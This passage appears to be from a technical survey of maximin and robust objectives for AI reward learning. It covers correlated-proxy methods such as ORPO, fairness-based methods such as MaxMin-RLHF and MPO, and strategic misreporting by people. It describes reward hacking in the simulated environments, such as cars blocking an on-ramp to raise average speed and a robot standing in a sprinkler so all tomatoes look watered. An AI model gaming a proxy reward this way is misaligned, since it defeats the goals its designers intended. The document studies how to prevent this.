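| Base model, about 7,000 comparisons: AlpacaEval | 18.5% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| Base model, about 7,000 comparisons: Arena-Hard | 10.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
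| Instruction-tuned model, larger dataset: AlpacaEval | 44.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| Instruction-tuned model, larger dataset: Arena-Hard | 38.4% | 38.0% | 41.5% |

The full method beat DPO on every measure in all four settings, though a few other methods beat the full method on individual measures. For the base model, most of the improvement came from the robust objective. The measures cover overall quality, so they don't show how much of the gain came from less reward hacking.

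*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains an ensemble of policies with DPO. Each policy implies a reward function, and the final policy maximizes the lowest of these rewards, with a KL penalty. To give the rewards a common zero point, the method adjusts each one using responses that the corresponding policy didn't train on.

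Both methods still take the comparisons as evidence of what people want. If people consistently prefer longer answers even when the extra text is useless, a reward function that penalizes length will fit the data badly, and the adversary will incur a large penalty for choosing it. A broader set could include every reward function that correlates well enough with the proxy. In a 2026 comparison, maximin over such a set did better than an ensemble.

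## From 2024: guarding against every reward that correlates with a proxy

If a designer assumes only that the proxy and true rewards tend to rise and fall together during ordinary behavior, the admissible set is much larger than an ensemble. The rewards in this set can differ enormously from the proxy in unusual situations, where reward hacking tends to happen.

### Correlation under a reference policy

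Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition of reward hacking that applies only to reasonable proxies. An agent trained on the negative of the true reward would do badly, but nobody would call that reward hacking. They also wanted a threshold for how badly an agent must do before its behavior counts as hacking. They use a reference policy for both. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw explains that this policy represents the behavior designers had in mind when they wrote the reward, or the behavior that produced the data they learned the reward from.

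A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if the two have a positive correlation r over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. An earlier definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues turned out to allow only rescaled copies of the true reward. Other definitions limited how far the proxy could be from the true reward in any state, but realistic proxies can be wrong by any amount in rare states.

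One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward is higher when total commute time is lower. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with the true reward when people drive normally. But cars trained to maximize average speed learn to block an on-ramp, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.

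Some invented numbers show how a good correlation can hide this.

| Situation | Share of time under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flows freely | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Traffic jam | 49.99% | −1 | −1 |
| Blocked ramp | 0.01% | 2 | −20 |

The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is about 0.98 because blocked ramps are rare. But a policy that always blocks the ramp gets the highest possible proxy reward and the lowest possible true reward.

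### Penalizing unfamiliar behavior

Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far a policy departs from the reference policy by the chi-squared divergence between their occupancy measures. If we scale each occupancy measure to add up to 1, this is

D = Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

D is 0 for the reference policy and becomes large when a policy often does what the reference policy rarely does. Always blocking the ramp gives D = 1/0.0001 − 1 = 9,999.

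Let E be the policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) (E − √((1 − r²) D))

The method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), therefore trains the agent to maximize the proxy reward minus λ√D, where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. A better proxy needs a smaller penalty. In the ramp example, blocking the ramp raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations but adds a penalty of about 21.6, so it lowers the total that the agent is trained to maximize.

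The usual penalty in RLHF compares the two policies' actions instead of the situations they lead to. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the patient's blood glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a general guarantee about the true reward. For a chatbot that writes a single response, comparing actions is the same as comparing outcomes, because the response is both.

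The chi-squared divergence also penalizes behavior that is rare under the reference policy more heavily than the KL divergence does. If a policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely as the reference policy does, the KL divergence weights that response by log 1,000, or about 7, while the chi-squared divergence weights it by 1,000.

They tested the method in five environments. Besides traffic and insulin, these were:

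- a simulated pandemic, where the agent sets lockdown levels and the proxy leaves out political costs
- a small gridworld, where a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy adds a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered
- RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

In the insulin task, the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds.

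| | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Optimizing the proxy alone led to reward hacking every time, and the occupancy penalty always improved on the reference policy. But these results are for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose it that way.

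### The worst case in closed form

ORPO maximizes a lower bound, which may be lower than the true worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead apply maximin to the set of all reward functions that have a correlation of r with the proxy. They normalize the functions by giving them all the same mean and standard deviation under the reference policy, which we can set to 0 and 1. Because r is positive, the set can't contain both a function and its negative, a pair that would leave a reduced-impact AI with nothing to do.

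The worst case has an exact formula, which we can derive in three steps:

1. Rescale the proxy so that it also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every reward function in the set is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times some function u, which also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy.
2. Describe the policy's departure from the reference policy by the ratio μ/μ_ref − 1 for each state-action pair. This is E times the proxy, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The whole departure has a mean square of D under the reference policy, so the remainder has a mean square of D − E².
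3. The policy's gain is the average product of the reward and the departure, so the proxy part contributes rE. The adversary can choose only u, and does the most damage by pointing it directly against the remainder.

The guaranteed improvement over the reference policy is therefore

r E − √(1 − r²) √(D − E²)

Liu and colleagues derive this with Lagrange multipliers. Fixing the standard deviation makes the set nonconvex, so they also check that the solution is the global minimum. It is, because the adversary's remaining choices form a sphere, and a linear function on a sphere has no other local minimum.

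Suppose r = 0.6, so that √(1 − r²) = 0.8.

| | Proxy gain E | Divergence D | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2 | 8 | 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × √4 = −0.4 |
| Policy B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.8 × √0.25 = +0.5 |

Policy A has the higher proxy score but might be worse than the reference policy, while policy B can't be worse as long as the true reward is in the set. Half of A's divergence is unrelated to the proxy, compared with a tenth of B's. A policy's guarantee is positive exactly when E²/D is greater than 1 − r², which is 0.64 here.

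ORPO's bound is positive under the same condition, so the two methods classify the same policies as safe. The bound is −0.44 for A and +0.39 for B. The methods can still rank safe policies differently. With r = 0.6, ORPO's penalized score is 0.47 for a policy with E = 3 and D = 10, and 0.40 for one with E = 2 and D = 4, so it ranks the first higher. Maximin ranks the second higher, by 1.2 to 1.0.

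A guaranteed gain may also be impossible. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves on the reference policy under both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy has a bound above zero. Since the exact worst case has the same sign as their bound, a maximin agent would keep to the reference policy in that problem.

### Actions the reference policy never takes

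If the reference policy never blocks the ramp, the correlation contains no information about blocked ramps. The adversary can then set the reward for blocking it to −20 or −20 billion without changing r, the mean or the standard deviation. D is infinite for any policy that might block the ramp, so that policy's reward has no lower bound.

This makes the agent cautious about the situations the designer didn't consider, but it also rules out useful new behavior. The reference policy therefore needs some variety. In the tomato gridworld, it takes random actions 10% of the time, which gives the agent room to improve.

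### The 2026 experiments

Liu and colleagues used the same five environments and trained every policy on the proxy alone, with five random seeds. They compared maximin with ORPO and with a version of ORPO with better estimates of μ/μ_ref. They also tested a linear version of maximin in two environments. Worst-case scores are in standard deviations of the true reward, with the reference policy at 0. They exclude state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits.

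| | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO with better estimates | Maximin | Linear maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: true reward | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Traffic: worst case | 0 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic: true reward | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Pandemic: worst case | 0 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Insulin (thousands): true reward | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
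| Insulin: worst case | 0 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Tomatoes: true reward | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| Tomatoes: worst case | 0 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| RLHF: true reward | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |
| RLHF: worst case | 0 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

Maximin had the best worst-case score except in the tomato gridworld. The policy that scored best there spent about three times as long in unfamiliar situations as maximin did, but maximin would score higher only if those situations were worth less than about −13,500. ORPO earned the highest true reward in the traffic, tomato and RLHF tasks. In the pandemic task, ORPO earned less true reward than the reference policy, so it was reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

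For RLHF, Liu and colleagues also trained a language model on the mean score of five reward models. That model's true reward was 16.12, lower than maximin's or ORPO's, and they report that its worst-case reward was also lower than maximin's. All five reward models started from the same small pretrained model, so they probably shared many errors.

The worst-case scores favor maximin because they use the same set of reward functions, with the same r, that it trained on. In a second, less circular test on the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlation levels, including levels the agents hadn't trained on. Maximin had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels.

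All the trained policies' worst-case scores in the table are negative. An agent could guarantee 0 by copying the reference policy, so one that maximized the worst case would never score below 0. The trained policies mostly improved on the true reward, but none was guaranteed to improve under every reward in this set.

Part of the difficulty is estimating μ/μ_ref. In large environments, both methods train a discriminator network to tell which policy produced a state-action pair, then calculate the ratio from its output. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's original code barely trained this network. In the traffic environment, its loss stayed near 1.4, about the same as guessing. With many more training steps, the loss fell below 0.2, and the ORPO policy spent about half as much time in situations the reference policy never visits.

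Longer training helped much less in the pandemic and insulin environments. Liu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The pandemic scores came from only 20 simulated runs per policy. By the formula, ORPO's worst case of −5.3 million would require a D of about 55 trillion, and it is hard to believe that 20 runs could measure that accurately. The ranking of the methods is more credible than the size of the gaps between their scores.

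### Restricting rewards to known features

The worst reward function in such a large set may be absurd, penalizing one combination of speeds on one stretch of road and rewarding a nearly identical one. Liu and colleagues' linear version allows only weighted sums of known features, which in traffic are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary can still choose the weights, but because each weight applies everywhere, the adversary can't single out whatever the agent happens to do.

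The formula no longer applies, so the method finds the worst weights numerically. It transforms the features so they are uncorrelated and on the same scale, then requires the weights on the transformed features to be nonnegative. This isn't quite the same as requiring nonnegative weights on the original features, so a designer who knows that speed is good can't be sure the weight on speed will be nonnegative.

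Designers can read the worst-case weights to see where a policy is vulnerable. For most of the traffic policies, the largest weight was on the distance between cars, which suggests that designers should handle that feature more carefully in the proxy.

Both test environments also show what happens when the proxy has the wrong features. The true traffic reward uses commute time where the proxy uses speed, and the true pandemic reward includes the political cost that the proxy omits. The table gives each policy's worst case over weighted sums of the proxy's features, then over weighted sums of the true reward's features.

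| | ORPO | Maximin | Linear maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: proxy's features | −0.69 | −0.06 | +0.20 |
| Traffic: true features | −0.83 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic: proxy's features | −2.41 | −1.11 | +0.65 |
| Pandemic: true features | −2.65 | −1.11 | −0.17 |

With the features it trained on, the linear version guaranteed an improvement over the reference policy in both environments. With the true features it lost that guarantee, while the general version's scores stayed the same. The linear version still did better than the general one in the pandemic environment, and it earned more true reward in both environments, so an imperfect list of features can be better than none. But the linear version's scores over the unrestricted set were far worse, at −11,900 and −682,000.

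Some tasks don't have an obvious list. The insulin simulator offers many measures of health, and Liu and colleagues say that choosing among them takes medical knowledge. They therefore didn't test the linear version there.

### Choosing the correlation

The designer also has to choose r. If the true r is 0.4 instead of 0.6, policy B's guaranteed gain falls from 0.5 to about 0.14, and if r is below about 0.32, no gain is guaranteed. If the true correlation is higher than the designer assumed, the guarantee still holds, because it rises with r for any policy that improves on the proxy.

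Liu and colleagues trained agents with r from 0.1 to 0.9 and selected the value with the best worst-case return. They chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for insulin, and 0.4 for both tomatoes and RLHF. This method doesn't measure how well the proxy correlates with the true reward. It also compares scores over different sets of rewards, and a higher r usually makes a good score easier to get. For tomatoes, r = 0.2 had a better worst case than 0.4 (−0.72 against −1.37), unless the situations missing from the score are worth less than about −300.

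The choice of r matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues report maximin's true reward for all nine values of r in every environment except RLHF. In 23 of these 36 cases, the agent did worse than the reference policy. ORPO, with penalties calculated from the same values of r, did worse than the reference policy in 21. At r = 0.1, the maximin agent's true reward was far below the reference policy's in all four environments, even though such a low r should have kept the agent close to that policy. This is more evidence that training didn't find the maximin policy. But the rule for selecting r doesn't require the true reward, and the agents trained with the selected values all beat the reference policy.

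They suggest two better ways to deal with an unknown r. One is to minimize the largest regret across possible values of r, which they leave to future work. The other is to have people score a sample of the reference policy's behavior and calculate the correlation between those scores and the proxy. If the correlation is 0.6 in a sample of 100 state-action pairs, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. Planning for the lower end would reduce policy B's guarantee to about 0.24.

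But a sample can miss the rare situations that matter most. In the ramp example, a sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including a blocked ramp. If the sample includes none, the sample correlation is exactly 1, the penalty disappears, and the agent blocks the ramp.

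## From 2024: serving the worst-off group of people

An admissible set can also contain the reward functions of different groups of people, in which case the argument for maximin is fairness. Researchers began training language models on this principle in 2024, but John Rawls and John Harsanyi had already disputed whether fairness requires it.

### Rawls and Harsanyi

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, people behind the veil don't know their own status, race, gender, assets or abilities, so they can't favor themselves. Rawls argued that they would choose cautiously because they have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in any given position, they care little about gains above a decent minimum, and the worst positions under other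 principles might be intolerable. They would therefore accept inequalities only if these were "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society", as quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*.

Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil should assume they are equally likely to end up in any position. Their expected utility is then the society's average utility, so they would choose whatever maximizes it. In a 1975 critique of Rawls, he objected that maximin gives the worst-off person absolute priority, even when that person has very little at stake and everyone else has a great deal.

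Suppose one person in a society of 1,000 has a utility of 10 and the other 999 have 20 each. A reform would lower the first person's utility by 0.1 and raise everyone else's by 40. Someone following maximin would have to reject it because the worst-off person loses. Maximizing total utility can instead be harsh on the worst-off person. If a different reform took 9 from that person and gave 0.01 to each of the others, the total would rise by 0.99, so a utilitarian would have to support it.

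Rawls meant maximin for a society's basic institutions, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. It isn't obvious whether a widely used language model counts as one of these institutions. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that philosophers disagree about whether private corporations belong to the "basic structure" that Rawls's principles govern.

### Why Harsanyi's theorem leads to a sum

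Harsanyi had already published an argument in 1955 for summing people's utilities that doesn't depend on a veil of ignorance. His theorem assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society does so too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is.

The indifference assumption means that society's ranking can depend only on each person's expected utility. If a coin flip decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two lotteries, and so is society's. With other odds, both are averages weighted by those odds. Society's utility must therefore be linear in individual utilities, which makes it a weighted sum of them plus a constant, though the theorem doesn't supply the weights. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, note that sums have been the predominant measure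 of social welfare since this result.

Maximin has to violate one of the assumptions. Suppose there is one dose of medicine for Ann and Ben, and whoever gets it has a utility of 1 while the other has 0. If we apply maximin to expected utilities, flipping a coin for the dose scores 0.5 and giving it to either person scores 0. Society then prefers the flip to both of its possible results, which an expected-utility maximizer can't do.

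If we instead apply maximin to final outcomes, the flip scores 0 too, but the rule can go against everyone's wishes. A flip that gives 10 to either Ann or Ben is worth 5 to each of them in advance, but maximin over outcomes ranks a sure 1 for each above this flip.

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that society should prefer to flip the coin for the dose, because this gives both people a fair chance. Anyone who agrees has a reason to reject Harsanyi's assumption that society maximizes expected utility. The methods for language models take the minimum of expected rewards, which also ranks the coin flip higher.

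### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested which principle people choose for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 participants, of whom 2,101 passed the comprehension checks, for a game about harvesting trees. Each participant played in a group of four whose fields had different numbers of trees. Participants chose whether the group's assistant should follow the principle of collecting as many trees as possible, by helping in the densest fields, or that of helping the most disadvantaged players. Some chose before they knew which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

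| Study | Participants | Version | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Players knew that the other three were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labeled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The odds ratio compares the odds that people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off with the odds for people who knew which field was theirs. Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, report that almost 75% of people behind the veil made this choice. They give inconsistent figures for the comparison group, describing its share both as about half as large and as almost 25%. They write that the pattern appeared in all five versions, but the effect in the fifth was not significant.

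Weidinger and colleagues then asked participants to choose again for a new field. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now have earned more by switching, 66% of the veil group and 30% of the others kept their choice. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and would now have gained by switching, only 29% and 33% did.

Participants seem to have chosen what they thought was fair to the group, and not just the safest bet for themselves. In study 1, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. Their reasons don't fit Rawls's or Harsanyi's account of a self-interested chooser.

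This is decent evidence that many people would want an AI assistant to help the disadvantaged if they didn't know their own position, but it doesn't show public support for strict maximin. The participants lived in the United Kingdom and had only two principles to choose from. In earlier experiments, Norman Frohlich and colleagues found support for a hybrid that guarantees a minimum and otherwise maximizes the total. Nobody in the tree game had to weigh a tiny loss to the worst-off against a large gain to everyone else, which is Harsanyi's hard case. The wording may also have mattered, since participants in study 5 saw charts of the same outcomes but no mention of disadvantaged players. When Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) gave people moral dilemmas, reasoning behind the veil made them more likely to favor the greater good.

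### MaxMin-RLHF

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single reward model. Suppose 80% of people choose response A over response B nine times out of ten, and the other 20% choose B nine times out of ten. A wins 74% of the pooled comparisons, so its fitted reward is 1.05 higher than B's. Separate reward models would put A 2.20 above B for the majority and 2.20 below B for the minority, so the pooled model's gap is off by 1.15 for the majority and 3.24 for the minority.

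Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, generalize this into what they call an impossibility result. They define a group's alignment gap as the value it would get from a model trained only for that group, minus what it gets from the pooled model. They derive a lower bound on the gap that is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more unusual preferences. Closing the gap is a demanding standard, though, because whenever two groups have different ideal models, any single model, including one trained by maximin, leaves a gap for at least one of them.

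Their alternative begins by sorting people into groups with an expectation-maximization algorithm, which repeats two steps until the groups stop changing:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.

Developers have to choose the number of groups beforehand, and they need several comparisons from each person, which can be hard to get. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average. If two groups have opposite preferences but their members pick their group's favorite only 60% of the time, sorting people by three votes each would put about 35% of them in the wrong group, even with perfect reward models.

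The language model then learns to

maximize over π: min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_u is the reward for group u. At each step, the algorithm calculates every group's average reward under the current model, finds the group with the lowest, and updates the model to raise that group's reward. When another group falls to the bottom, the training switches to that one. Because the algorithm averages each group's reward over all prompts before taking the minimum, the model can please one group on some prompts and another group on others, which an ensemble's minimum would not reward.

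The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write movie reviews. The majority group, which made up 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. A model trained on the pooled reward wrote long, positive reviews, while the maximin model wrote short, positive ones. The conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both short and positive.

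The larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the human annotators. Each of three datasets combined 30 simulated people from each of two groups, A and B, and the algorithm sorted everyone into the correct group within four rounds. For comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues trained single-reward models on data in which group A outnumbered group B by up to 10 to 1. At 10 to 1 on the first dataset, the pooled reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42.0% of the minority's. The next table gives each trained model's win rate against the original Tulu2-7B, as judged by GPT-4, first for group A and then for group B.

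| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8%, 44.0% | 55.6%, 51.7% | 55.6%, 48.9% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8%, 48.0% | 52.1%, 49.4% | 58.1%, 46.7% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Even compared with the best single-reward model for group A, maximin lowered that group's win rate by only about 0.3 points on the first and third datasets and 1 point on the second. Group B gained 10 to 15 points compared with the 10:1 models. But the maximin model learned from equal numbers of people in each group, so the 1:1 models are the fairest comparison. Against those, group B gained 8, 2 and 3 points. The tests also used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.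 Group B did better under maximin in all 12 comparisons, so the benefit is probably real, but the tests are too small to show that group A, the majority, loses almost nothing.

### Group losses and blended models

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) extends DPO, which doesn't use a reward model, by minimizing the largest training loss of any group. Training losses come from probabilities, so they have no arbitrary zero point. But a high loss means the model predicts a group's choices badly, which isn't the same as serving the group badly. A group whose members agree 90% of the time can reach an average loss of 0.33, but people who choose at random have an average loss of at least 0.69 whatever the model does, so the method could concentrate on people it can't help.

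Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid a further round of reinforcement learning. They start with a finished model π_k for each group or goal and combine the models' probabilities:

π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^λ₁ × … × π_K(y | x)^λ_K

The weights λ_k are nonnegative and add up to 1, and a short optimization finds the ones that give the maximin policy. Suppose one model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and another gives them 10%, 60% and 30%. By symmetry the best weights are equal, and the blend gives 31%, 31% and 38%. This makes C, the compromise, the most likely response, whereas averaging the probabilities would make it the least likely.

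To stop one low-scoring reward from setting every minimum, Wang and colleagues subtract

β log E_ref[exp(r_k/β)]

from each reward r_k, where the expectation is over the reference policy's responses. The subtracted amount is the highest value that any model can achieve for r_k after the KL penalty, so every group's best possible score becomes zero. The rule is then minimax regret, and MPO minimizes the largest of the alignment gaps that Chakraborty and colleagues defined.

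In tests with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues report that their method performed comparably to MaxMin-RLHF or better, while using much less computation.

### What pooled comparisons cost

Ordinary RLHF averages people's choices rather than their utilities, so it is not a true averaging alternative to maximin. Aouad and colleagues show how much the two averages can differ. Suppose 70% of people value a response at 1, 30% value it at −10, and everyone values the alternative at 0. The average utility of the response is −2.3. The people who mildly like it choose it 73% of the time, and the others almost never do, so it wins 51% of the pooled comparisons and RLHF favors it. Both maximin and average utility would favor the alternative, which protects the minority.

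Aouad and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the data, RLHF weights each person's utilities by how variable that person's choices are, so people with the strongest preferences count least. Their "sign estimator" changes the training loss to correct this and recovers the average ranking if tastes are distributed symmetrically. In simulations, the estimator reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%.

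Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the problem can get. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with every utility difference multiplied by s, so a higher s means more consistent choices. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

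(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

however many people take part. This is 1.08 for s = 1 and 2.53 for s = 5. At s = 5, then, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility. The limit exists because a single choice reveals little about how much the person cares.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It chooses the policy that does best in head-to-head comparisons against its strongest rival, so it is also a maximin rule, but over rival policies instead of objectives. RLHF's distortion is at least roughly s even without a KL constraint, and it can grow exponentially in s with one.

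Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF as a decent utilitarian method in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They study the mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the model produced before RLHF. They address the exponential distortion by clipping the rewards, which limits the influence of extreme estimates.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person for training. They measured distortion separately for six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age, expertise and having children. In the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, worse than the 1.12 from choosing coffees at random. Nash learning raised the population's average welfare but lowered it for several of the groups.

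Their own method reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08 by serving different mixtures of coffees to different groups. The method matches the best possible bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even when groups overlap. If half of all users want one answer and half want another, any single policy satisfies half of them on average, while a model that knows who is asking can satisfy everyone. This removes the conflict when an answer affects only its reader, but not when people disagree about a decision that affects all of them, such as whether a model should give anyone instructions for breaking into cars.

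Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of 20 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled reward model predicted 56.2% of one group's choices but only 41.2% and 40.3% of the others'. Training a separate reward model for each group raised these figures to 63.5%, 68.8% and 73.1%. They blame the majority's dominance, but the groups were equal in size, so there was no majority. The pooled model's overall accuracy was 46.9%, worse than a coin flip, and they didn't train a language model on any of the rewards. The result shows that one simple reward model can't represent conflicting tastes, but it is only weak evidence of what happens to real minorities.

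### Who counts as worst-off

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proves that the error from limited data shrinks at the same rate whether developers maximize average welfare or the welfare of the worst-off group. Statistics therefore doesn't settle the choice. But maximin requires someone to draw the groups, and the answer can depend on where the lines go. In this example, the four kinds of user are equally common:

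| | Young novices | Young experts | Older novices | Older experts | Lowest by age | Lowest by expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Policy Q | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |

Maximin chooses P if we group people by age and Q if we group them by expertise. If we use all four groups, it chooses Q, whose lowest group score is 3, compared with 2 for P. P has the higher population average, 5 to 4.5, however we group people. With smaller groups, averages hide fewer people's views, but developers have less data on each group, and one person who dislikes everything could determine the minimum. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction.

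Which group counts as worst-off depends on how rewards are scaled as well as on how people are grouped. A reward model's unit depends on how consistently people choose. If one group picks its favorite of two responses 90% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, the fitted rewards differ by 2.20 and 0.41, even if both groups care equally. Suppose we set each group's favorite response to zero, much as MPO does. When both groups get their less preferred response, the more consistent group appears to be worse off. If we instead set the less preferred response to zero and give both groups their favorites, the less consistent group scores 0.41 against 2.20 and counts as worst-off, even though it has the response it prefers.

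Rawls compared people's positions by their "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than by their satisfaction. He thought everyone needs these goods whatever their aims. Developers could similarly compare how often a model gives each group correct answers or completes its requests. These rates have the same zero and unit for everyone, but they would leave out anything a group cares about that nobody has thought to measure.

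## From 2025: misreporting and vetoes under worst-case targets

If an AI serves whoever is worst off, people can gain by appearing worse off than they are. Suppose an AI has to choose between options A and B for two people, who report how good each option is for them on a scale from 0 to 10. Their honest reports are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 8 | 5 |
| Second person | 4 | 5 |
| Minimum | 4 | 5 |
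| Average | 6 | 5 |

Maximin picks B. If the first person reports B as 3 instead, B's minimum falls to 3 and maximin picks A, which is worth 3 more to that person. (An AI that can randomize would pick A only a third of the time after this lie, but the first person can get A for certain by reporting 4 for A and 3 for B.)

Averaging can be manipulated too. Honest reports lead to A, but if the second person reports a value of 1 for A, A's average falls to 4.5 and the choice switches to B.

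### One report as a veto

The two rules differ more when many people take part. Suppose 999 people share the second person's values. Under maximin, the first person's lie works as before, because A's minimum is still 4 and B's is still 3. Under averaging, one report out of 1,000 can't move an option's average by more than 0.01, so a lie can change the choice only when the options are almost tied. This is true only because the scale has limits. Without them, someone could report a million and decide the outcome.

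Maximin gives each person a veto, because an option that anyone gives the lowest permitted score loses to any option with a higher minimum. A person can get more than a veto by giving every option a low score. If everyone else scores every option at 1 or above, someone who reports 1 for their favorite and less for the rest sets every option's minimum, so the AI picks that favorite.

Misreporting can do a lot of damage. Suppose 999 people value A at 1 and B at 10, and one person values A at 8 and B at 7.9. If everyone reports honestly, maximin picks B. If the last person instead reports 1 for A and 0 for B, maximin picks A, and that person gains 0.1 while everyone else loses 9 each. If people with different favorites all do this, every option may end up with a minimum of 0, and maximin can't choose between them.

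Rescaling the reports changes who benefits from lying and how. If we set each person's favorite to zero, maximin becomes minimax regret. In the two-person example, A's largest shortfall is then 1 and B's is 3, so the first person gets A without lying. But the second person can report A's value as 1, which raises A's largest shortfall to 4 and switches the choice to B. The same lie works if 999 people share the first person's values. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) suggests minimax-regret approaches as less manipulable than the kind of averaging in ordinary RLHF, but here one person can still decide the outcome for 1,000.

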